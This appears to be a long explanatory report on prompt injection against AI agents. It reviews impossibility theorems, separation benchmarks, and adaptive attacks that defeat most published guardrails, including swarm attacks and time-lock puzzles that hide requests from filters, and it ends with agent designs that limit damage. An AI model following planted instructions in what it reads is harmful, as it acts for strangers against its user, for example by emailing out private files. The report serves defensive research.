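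The cost of maintaining a wrapper is less certain than before, because AI may make flaws easier to find but also make repairs cheaper. A wrapper that was too expensive to maintain in 2023 might be affordable now. But small projects may still fall behind. In the programs that Lbath and colleagues examined, outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the bulk reports they received.

Too many reports can exhaust the maintainers of even a sound program, so their decision to give up is convincing only if they give a reason others can check. XmiliaH gave one for vm2 by pointing to the calls that Node intercepted before vm2's code could. More maintainers might have found those calls sooner, but they would still have had to change the design.

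## Can any wrapper make a model ignore instructions in the text it reads?

Nobody has built a wrapper that makes a language model ignore planted instructions every time. A model handles its user's request and a stranger's text in the same way from the first step, so nobody can point to a specific gap, as XmiliaH could with the calls that reached Node without passing through vm2's code. Several mathematical results limit what such wrappers can do, though they rule out less than their titles suggest.

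### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. When the assistant from the earlier example reads the meeting notes, the software around it joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the notes into a single text. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the user typed it or an outsider planted it in the notes.

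The software marks where each part of the model's input begins and ends, and a well-written program stops outsiders from inserting genuine markers. But the markers are themselves input. The model has learned from examples to treat text after one marker differently from text after another, and nothing forces it to do so. A processor, by contrast, can block any attempt to run code from memory set aside for data.

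Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put this in formal terms. Suppose someone sees only the numbers at one point inside the model and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of text produce the same numbers equally often, to 1, when they never produce the same number. If TV is 0.98, even the best guess is wrong 1% of the time.

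Instructions and data use the same words, so the embeddings of their individual tokens must overlap to some extent. Deeper in the model, a token's representation also depends on its position and the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap remains. They therefore show only that the architecture doesn't guarantee that a trained model can tell instructions from data, and a trained model might still be able to. Their theorem also doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or agents in which an outside program authorises each tool call.

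### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure how well models keep the two apart. In one test, the model must judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative. The text also contains an unrelated request for the word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly followed that request instead of analysing it.

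Zverev and colleagues ran each test twice, once with the extra request among the instructions and once in the data. They counted only the cases where the model answered it as an instruction. The separation score is the share of those cases in which the model did not also answer it as data, so a perfect model would score 100%. They used 9,160 tests on nine models and then tried to improve the scores:

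| Model | No extra measures | Best prompt wording | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% |
| Average of all seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% |

Further training came closest to solving the problem, but it made the models less useful. When the extra requests were genuine instructions, the open models answered an average of 67.8% of them before the training and 50.0% after it.

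The low scores without extra measures are partly due to the test's design, which put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to follow what users write. GPT-4's high score with better wording may also be too high, because GPT-4 helped write the test set. Even with that score, it followed hundreds of requests that it should have treated as data. *SecOPD* (2026) adds that searching for a telltale word can overstate failures, because a model may quote the planted request without following it.

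The extra requests were also harmless. A model that analyses the text and then names a group of crows may just be answering everything it was asked, so these scores don't measure how often it would send a payroll file to a stranger.

### Newer models and better training

Later work achieved similar separation with much less loss of usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to a planted one. On the test set from Zverev and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B followed 99.7% of planted requests before this training and 4.0% after it. Its scores on eight measures of ordinary usefulness fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

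In training, an earlier version of the method always put the planted request at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model sometimes gave an empty reply. When Chen and colleagues varied where the planted request appeared, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

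A model can also pass these tests by ignoring text that it needs. Meeting notes often contain sentences that look like instructions, such as a reminder for someone to send the budget by Friday, and a translation or summary may have to include them. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,168 tests that distinguish ignoring such text from treating it as data. In one test, the model has to list the universities in a text that also contains a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has treated the question as an instruction, one that includes Stanford in its list has treated it as data, and one that does neither has ignored it.

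| Model | Did not follow the planted question | Did not ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign training | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |

None of the 48 combinations of model, reasoning setting and defence did well on both measures. Letting models reason at length before answering reduced how often they followed planted questions by 12.6 percentage points on average, but barely changed how often they ignored them. The attacks were fixed in advance, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Companies have since released stronger models, which may score differently.

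More capable models can be worse at ignoring instructions in the text they read. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents that each contained three harmless leftovers, such as an editor's note or a remark about the output format. A model passed only if it did the user's task correctly and ignored all three. Without extended reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model passed 66.0% of the tests and the largest passed 37.6%. Su and colleagues think larger models look harder for hidden structure in a document and so mistake stray remarks for requests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, recovered part of the loss.

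Developers can also change how the model represents its input. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that "send" in the notes starts out with different numbers from "send" in the request. This raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points over models with the same training but no rotation. On one set of prompt injection tests, it cut the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 28.1%. The training included no attacks, so combining rotation with training on attacks might work better. But these models still followed many planted instructions, even though every token was reliably labeled from the start. A model still has to learn how to treat the text labeled as data.

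### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

David C set out the UK National Cyber Security Centre's position in December 2025. Query parameters work because the database parses the query before it processes the customer's name. A model has no such step, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to give data less weight are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't have. He therefore thinks prompt injection may be worse than SQL injection, because developers may never be able to prevent it as completely.

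Narisetty and colleagues attribute the difference to the language itself. SQL has a strict grammar, so a database can identify where a value belongs, while ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from information. Even labeling data perfectly would not fully solve the problem, because a user may ask the assistant to do the tasks assigned to that user in a set of notes. The assistant then has to follow some of the instructions in the notes and ignore others.

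David C also warns that prompt injection could repeat the history of SQL injection. By the time SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, many websites depended on databases but few had protected them, and years of data leaks followed. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he thinks a similar wave of breaches may follow if they don't design for prompt injection. He writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, which is hard to reconcile with its third place on the 2024 list of dangerous weaknesses. If it is more common than he says, the comparison is even less reassuring, because developers have had a nearly complete fix for SQL injection for decades.

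He still recommends making attacks harder, for instance by marking outside text as data. But he warns against products that promise to "stop" prompt injection and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. He says that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use of a language model.

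This argument is based on how current models work, and "may never" is a forecast. Other researchers have tried to prove that some defences must fail.

### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it, and checked the proof with the proof-checking program Lean. They treat all possible prompts as points in a space, with similar prompts close together. A function f gives each prompt x a risk score f(x), and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the threshold. Prompts that score below τ are safe, and those that score above it are unsafe. The wrapper D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x). Ideally, it would have three properties:

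- It is continuous, so a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in the rewritten prompt.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- It is complete, meaning that every output is strictly safe: f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

No wrapper can have all three if the risk score changes continuously and the space of prompts is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

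If you change a safe prompt little by little until it becomes unsafe, its score first reaches τ at some point z. The wrapper leaves the safe prompts just before z unchanged, and because it is continuous, it must leave z unchanged too. But z scores exactly τ, not below it, so the wrapper isn't complete. Bhatt and colleagues call this *boundary fixation*.

The simplest example has prompts from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Here are two possible wrappers:

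| Prompt x | D(x) = min(x, 0.5) | Send every x ≥ 0.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

The wrapper min(x, 0.5) is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged. It fails only because its highest score is exactly 0.5, and a complete wrapper must keep every score strictly below that threshold. If a score of exactly 0.5 counted as safe, this wrapper would have all three properties. A team could also set the threshold slightly below the level at which real harm begins, but the wrapper would then alter some harmless prompts.

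The other wrapper is complete, but it jumps, leaving a prompt at 0.499 unchanged and sending one at 0.5 all the way to 0. A classifier that refuses every prompt above a certain score behaves much like this, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A jump is often acceptable in practice, because refusing a request after a small change of wording may annoy users but doesn't make the system less secure.

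Real prompts consist of separate tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues also proved a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't require continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This restriction is mild, because the wrapper is meant to turn attacks into something harmless. But the model then receives the same text whether the original prompt was an attack or a safe prompt, so any software that detects attacks has to check the prompt before the wrapper rewrites it.

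### When prompts stay unsafe

Boundary fixation gives an output at the threshold, which may be harmless. To prove that some outputs stay above it, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition:

G > ℓ × (K + 1)

G is how steeply the risk rises at z in the most dangerous direction. The wrapper multiplies the distance between any two prompts by at most K. ℓ is the most that the wrapper changes the risk per unit of distance it moves a prompt.

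The wrapper leaves z unchanged, so it rewrites a prompt at distance d from z into one at most K × d from z. It therefore moves the prompt by at most (K + 1) × d and lowers its risk by at most ℓ × (K + 1) × d. If the risk rises by more than that from z to the original prompt, the rewritten prompt is still unsafe.

For Llama 3 8B and an imagined wrapper, Bhatt and colleagues estimated G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1, and set K to 1. If the risk keeps rising at rate G, a prompt 0.1 away from z scores 0.5 above the threshold. The wrapper can lower that score by at most 0.2, so the prompt stays at least 0.3 above the threshold.

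In the one-dimensional example, the condition can't hold for any wrapper that changes a prompt. The risk rises by 1 for each unit of distance and falls by 1 for each unit the wrapper moves a prompt back, so G and ℓ are both 1, and the condition would require 1 to be greater than K + 1. The condition can hold only if the wrapper moves prompts in directions where the risk falls less steeply than it rises elsewhere.

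Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a map of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a wrapper designed to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would lower their risk fastest. The theorem predicted that three would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This confirms the mathematics, but few people would design a guardrail that way. On the same map, a wrapper that could jump up to eight squares left no prompt unsafe. Such jumps are much easier on a map than with a real prompt, whose meaning the wrapper would have to preserve.

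The map also describes how a user might ask for unsafe content, whereas the user in the meeting-notes example isn't the attacker. The theorem is general enough to cover planted instructions, but these measurements don't show how risk changes in a document that contains one.

Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover classifiers that refuse prompts, output filters, safety training, architectural changes to the model, human review or combinations of defences. That excludes most of the guardrails described so far, so a team can't cite the theorem as proof that its guardrail must fail.

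### Filters that can't keep up with the model

Refusing prompts avoids the trilemma, but the filter still has to recognise which ones to refuse. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask how much computation this takes. They assume the filter uses much less computation than the model. Otherwise, a company could use the filter in place of the model, and would also have to make sure that such a powerful filter was safe.

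Their proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. In one kind, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n:

answer = r^(2^t) mod n

Someone who knows the two prime numbers that multiply to n can take a shortcut. Suppose r is 2, t is 10 and n is 77, which is 7 × 11. Instead of squaring ten times, as other solvers must, they multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, then divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The answer is 2^4, or 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is expected to find them from n.

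An attacker can therefore create a puzzle quickly, use its answer to encrypt a harmful request, and hide both in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model in the proof extracts the puzzle, takes the time to solve it, decrypts the request, and carries it out. The filter doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

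The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in. It also assumes that the filter can query the model during the filter's training but can't inspect the model's inner workings when the filter is in use. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they admit that such a model is contrived.

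Ball and colleagues have proved that no low-compute filter can protect every possible model, but not that such filters fail for the models people use. They reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. A small filter may also fail for the simpler reason that it doesn't understand a language the large model reads well.

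They also prove that filtering a model's output can be infeasible, even for a filter that runs longer than the model. This applies only when harm is very hard to recognise, as in their example of a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. A program can check whether an email is going to the permitted colleague without solving any puzzle, so the theorem does not rule out a reference monitor that makes this check.

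Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from within the model, because judgement can't be separated from intelligence. David C expects models to remain confusable and wants fixed limits outside them. These views conflict less than they seem to. A program that checks the address on an outgoing email doesn't need to evaluate the text that led to the email, but it can't detect that the attachment is the wrong document.

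### Where models differ from older components

Planted instructions differ from the flaws in vm2 or Flash Player in several ways. A vm2 escape normally worked every time on a vulnerable version and stopped working once the maintainers properly fixed the flaw. A planted instruction may work on one run and fail on the next, so a developer can make it less likely to succeed but can never call the problem fixed.

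Narisetty and colleagues cite figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Whether 4.7% is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. The risk is much more serious if an attack can make the agent email out a payroll file than if it can only cause a wrong answer about crows, because the email can't be taken back.

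An AI company can also train its next model to resist the attacks that worked on the last one, whereas vm2's maintainers had no control over Node. Results from Chen and colleagues show that this training can help a great deal. But many companies that build agents rent their model from another company. They are in much the same position as vm2's maintainers, because a new version of the model may be more capable and still follow more of the stray instructions it reads.

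Finally, developers can't remove the model from an AI agent, because the model is the product. Browser makers could drop Flash Player because HTML5 did most of the same things, and Java programs could run without the Security Manager. People use an AI agent because it understands requests in ordinary language and acts on them, and attackers exploit that same ability. Nobody yet has a substitute that can do this without being vulnerable. An assistant that ignored every instruction in the meeting notes would be safer, but it couldn't do the tasks that the notes assign to its user.

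## How do guardrails hold up when attackers adapt to them?

The Defense Trilemma doesn't cover classifiers or safety training, so researchers have to test these defences by attacking the agents that use them. The first tests used ready-made collections of planted instructions, and many defences stopped nearly all of them. Most of those defences did far worse against attackers who could see an attempt fail, change it and try again.

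### Marking, training and screening

The simplest guardrails add something to the prompt. *Spotlighting* marks the source of text in a prompt so that the model can distinguish the user's words from outside text. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text. In the running example, the assistant would read the request to send the document, then the meeting notes, then the request again. A developer can add either guardrail in a few lines of code, even to a rented model, but both depend on the model using the additions as intended.

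Some defenses train the model itself. With an *instruction hierarchy*, the model learns to rank instructions by their source, so that the developer's outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a document. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, the method Chen and colleagues developed, train models on examples with instructions planted in the data. An instruction hierarchy can leave a model highly vulnerable even before an attacker adapts. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of one on GPT-4o-mini in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

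Classifiers screen text before it reaches the agent or after it leaves. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. They work with any agent because the agent doesn't have to change. But a classifier gets no information about what the user wants from the text, and a harmless reminder in meeting notes to send the budget by Friday can look much like an attack.

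A few guardrails rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret word and ignore the outside text. If the model fails, the text probably contains a planted instruction. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and flags any tool call that appears in both runs because it probably came from the outside text.

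### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, researchers write the planted instructions once and use them against every defence. The test takes little work, and other researchers can repeat it. But the attacks existed before the defence, so its developers may have trained it on similar ones. vm2's old claim to stop all known attacks had the same weakness.

In an adaptive test, the attacker keeps revising the attack, so the result depends on how much they know about the defence, what feedback they get and how many attempts they can make. Two adaptive tests of the same classifier can therefore give very different figures. Even a good adaptive test can't prove a defence secure, because a defence that passes has only withstood that attacker.

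### Twelve defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. Some defences were meant to stop planted instructions and others *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get a forbidden answer. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

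The team used several automated methods, including one that trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attempts. They assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, and not how much it cost to break. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. These are the results for the defences they tested on agents:

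| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

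AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The test conditions differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences.

The result for Meta-SecAlign is the most surprising, because its training had worked so well in tests by Chen and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues compare this result to earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Image models became more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had generated.

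Classifiers failed for a different reason. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages and didn't openly tell the model to disobey anyone. A classifier that blocked them would also block many genuine messages. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

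The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants succeeded in all of them. A case counted if any participant succeeded, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant could break every defence. But a company with a public product has to worry about the best attacker it attracts.

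### An attacker who knows less

Few real attackers have this much information. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker that sees only whether an attempt worked. An AI model writes a planted text, AutoDojo tries it on the defended agent, and the model revises it. This cycle runs only six times for each target. The attacking model has information about what kinds of defence exist, but not about which one it faces. It also has to write one text that works across several user requests, as a real attacker often would.

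On an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, the attacks in AgentDojo's tasks had these success rates:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes suspected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but more than a quarter of AutoDojo's attacks got through. PIGuard still helped, because AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard, but their attack received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which showed how close a failed text had come to getting through.

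Attack success also depends on the underlying model. On an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo raised the success rate against PIGuard to only 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no guardrail, so a guardrail that did nothing would appear to work if a company tested it on that model.

PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also reduced the agents' task completion rate by a quarter to a half, even when nobody was attacking, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

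Defences that limit what the agent can do held up better. DRIFT let through 9.0% of AutoDojo's attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 3.9% of the fixed attacks. Part of DRIFT is a language model that judges instructions, so an attacker can try to word an instruction to get past it. CaMeL tracks where information came from, so rewording a planted instruction doesn't help the attacker if the rules are correct. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models.

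### Requests that leave the decision to the text

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user's requests by how much they left to outside text. A request to change an address to one the user types in leaves nothing open. For a request to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent has to get the amount and recipient from the file. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the list determines what the agent does.

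Attacks succeeded most often when the text the agent read determined what action it took. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's success rate was 54.2% for these requests and 17.3% for fully specified ones. A planted item on a to-do list doesn't need to sound like an instruction to the model, because the user has already told the agent to do whatever is on the list. The request about the meeting notes falls in between, since the user names the action and the recipient but relies on the notes to specify the document.

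This also limits one of the more promising guardrails. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent again before each tool call, with a version of the outside text that has lost most of its power to direct the agent. If the agent no longer makes the call, the text probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks the call. When He, Zhu and colleagues adapted the attacks from Nasr and colleagues, 6.6% succeeded against AttriGuard on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences that had done well in fixed tests.

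AttriGuard used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent and had little effect on usefulness. But its designers, He and colleagues, ran the test themselves, and most defences that later failed had also looked strong in their designers' tests. AttriGuard also isn't meant to protect requests where an attacker's text fully determines the action, such as completing a to-do list that the attacker can edit.

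### What repeated attempts do

The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, rose steeply with repeated attempts but stayed below the rate expected if each attempt were independent. It is uncertain what kind of task was tested. Narisetty and colleagues describe coding tasks, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the same figures to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and doesn't mention coding.

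If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This overestimates the measured rates, most of all at a hundred attempts, because it treats every task as equally easy to attack. A simple model with easy and hard tasks fits much better:

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
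|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% chance in every task | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 7.5% chance in 63% of tasks, none in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 7.8% chance in 60% of tasks, 0.1% in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 64% | 85% |
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | No figure |

The gap between 99% and 63% is good news for the defender, because it means some tasks withstood a hundred attempts. But a company that saw only the single-attempt figure of 4.7% might not expect a persistent attacker to succeed in well over half of the tasks.

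The second and third rows of the table are almost the same up to a hundred attempts and then diverge, so the measurements can't show whether the hard tasks were safe or would have been broken after more attempts. These are only two of many possible explanations, and the attempts may not have been independent, because an attacker can learn from failures.

Few companies publish enough data to make this calculation. VentureBeat compared what three AI developers disclosed and found that only one gave attack success rates by number of attempts, from 1 to 200.

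### Have newer models improved?

Newer models do much better on most of the tests that companies report. In an early example, SecurityWeek reported that an adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

More recent rates are far lower. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

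The summary by Digital Applied doesn't make clear what the 0.41% measures. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 attempts, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against instructions planted in outside content and 99.99% against attacks made directly in the conversation. If the first score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. The lower score is more relevant to agents that read mail or web pages, because they mostly face planted instructions.

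These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. The earlier figures may not apply to the new models, because a more capable model isn't always better at ignoring planted instructions.

*Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people in Gray Swan's public competition made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Participants tried to make the agents do something harmful without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model.

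By autumn 2026, attacks from that competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4. But these were *transfer attacks*, written against other models. Although the people who wrote them had been adapting, the attacks are a fixed test for a new model.

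### A swarm of attacking agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a stronger adaptive test. They created 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task with several tools, and the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood pressure reading. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

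The attacker consists of 16 AI agents in teams of two. They share notes and their best results, and together get up to 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers turned off Google's protections outside the model, so this was a test of the models and not of complete products. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the models withstood these shares of the scenarios:

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
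|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Attackers succeeded in a third of the scenarios against the most resistant model. Still, Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the older Gemini models against the same attacker. The models with public weights resisted attacks poorly despite strong scores on general capability tests. This matters for companies that choose such a model because it is cheap and expect a guardrail to compensate for its weak resistance.

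Against Gemini 4 Argon, more attempts helped the attacker at least as much as the simple formula predicts. The attack broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320, compared with the roughly 26% expected at a constant rate. The attacking agents may have learned from their failures, though with only 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance. Against Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, repeated attempts achieved less than independent ones would have.

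Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals for the attacks, such as getting a model to record a blood pressure reading. A model can refuse to email a password to a stranger because the request is obviously dangerous, even if it would follow other planted instructions. A harmless request removes that reason to refuse, so the test measures only whether the model follows a stranger's instructions. The result probably overstates how often the same attack would cause serious harm, although an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps to do damage.

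A smaller comparison, closer to everyday use, took 80 AgentDojo scenarios with openly malicious goals and left Google's outside protections on. The target was Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the main test. A version of the swarm using GLM-5.3 as the attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The protections may explain much of the improvement over the main test, but the attacker was also weaker and had fewer attempts.

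### How many attempts does a real attacker get?

Companies that build agents don't promise to stop every attack. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and that the goal was to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists further defenses around Gemini, including classifiers, removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation. Google argues that these force attackers to use more resources or methods that are easier to detect.

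Real attackers may also have much less information and far fewer attempts than researchers. An attacker who knows the whole system and sees every result is unlikely in practice, according to He and colleagues. An outsider who edits the meeting notes usually doesn't know what the user will ask, can't watch the agent work and may get only one chance before someone notices the edit. For Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt and 63.0% with repeated attempts. The swarm also had the advantage of tailoring its text to one known request.

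This reply is convincing for a single attack on a single user, but an attacker can practise on their own account first. Anyone can open one with a popular assistant, try hundreds of texts and then plant the one that worked best. If the victim's agent uses the same model and guardrails, that text may succeed on the first try. A company can make practice harder by watching for accounts that test many attacks, though a patient attacker can spread the work over several accounts.

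An attacker can also plant one text where many agents will read it, such as on a popular web page. If 10,000 agents read it and the attack success rate is 0.5%, about 50 will follow it. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker who redirects payments can count the successes by watching the money arrive, without needing to see the failures.

Attacks can also become easier after a company has released its agent. In the swarm tests with 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 73% of scenarios against a copy of itself and 34% against Gemini 4 Argon. Defenders improve too, and Gemini 4 Argon withstood 87% against a copy of itself. But an agent that still uses the older model becomes easier to attack when a stronger model comes out, much as vm2 did when Node changed.

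## Which agent designs limit damage even when the model is fooled?

Stronger attackers matter less if fooling the model gains them little, so several research groups have designed agents to limit that gain. They assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the language model, and they build the surrounding software so that text from strangers can't authorise an action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict rule that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

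A reference monitor could enforce this easily if agents never needed outside text, but most useful tasks depend on some detail from it, such as a name, an amount or an address. The designs differ mainly in how they let that detail through.

### Two models and a controller

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed an early design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). It splits the assistant's work between two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools, but is never given text from outsiders. The *quarantined* model processes that text but has no tools. An ordinary program between them, called the controller, runs the tools and stores the results under short names.

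In the running example, suppose the user says that the address of the colleague, Bob, is in the meeting notes along with the document's name. The privileged model directs the controller to fetch the notes, and the controller returns only the variable name `$NOTES`. The quarantined model then reads the notes and extracts `$DOCUMENT` and `$ADDRESS`. The privileged model directs the controller to mail `$DOCUMENT` to `$ADDRESS` without seeing either value, and the controller fills in the real values.

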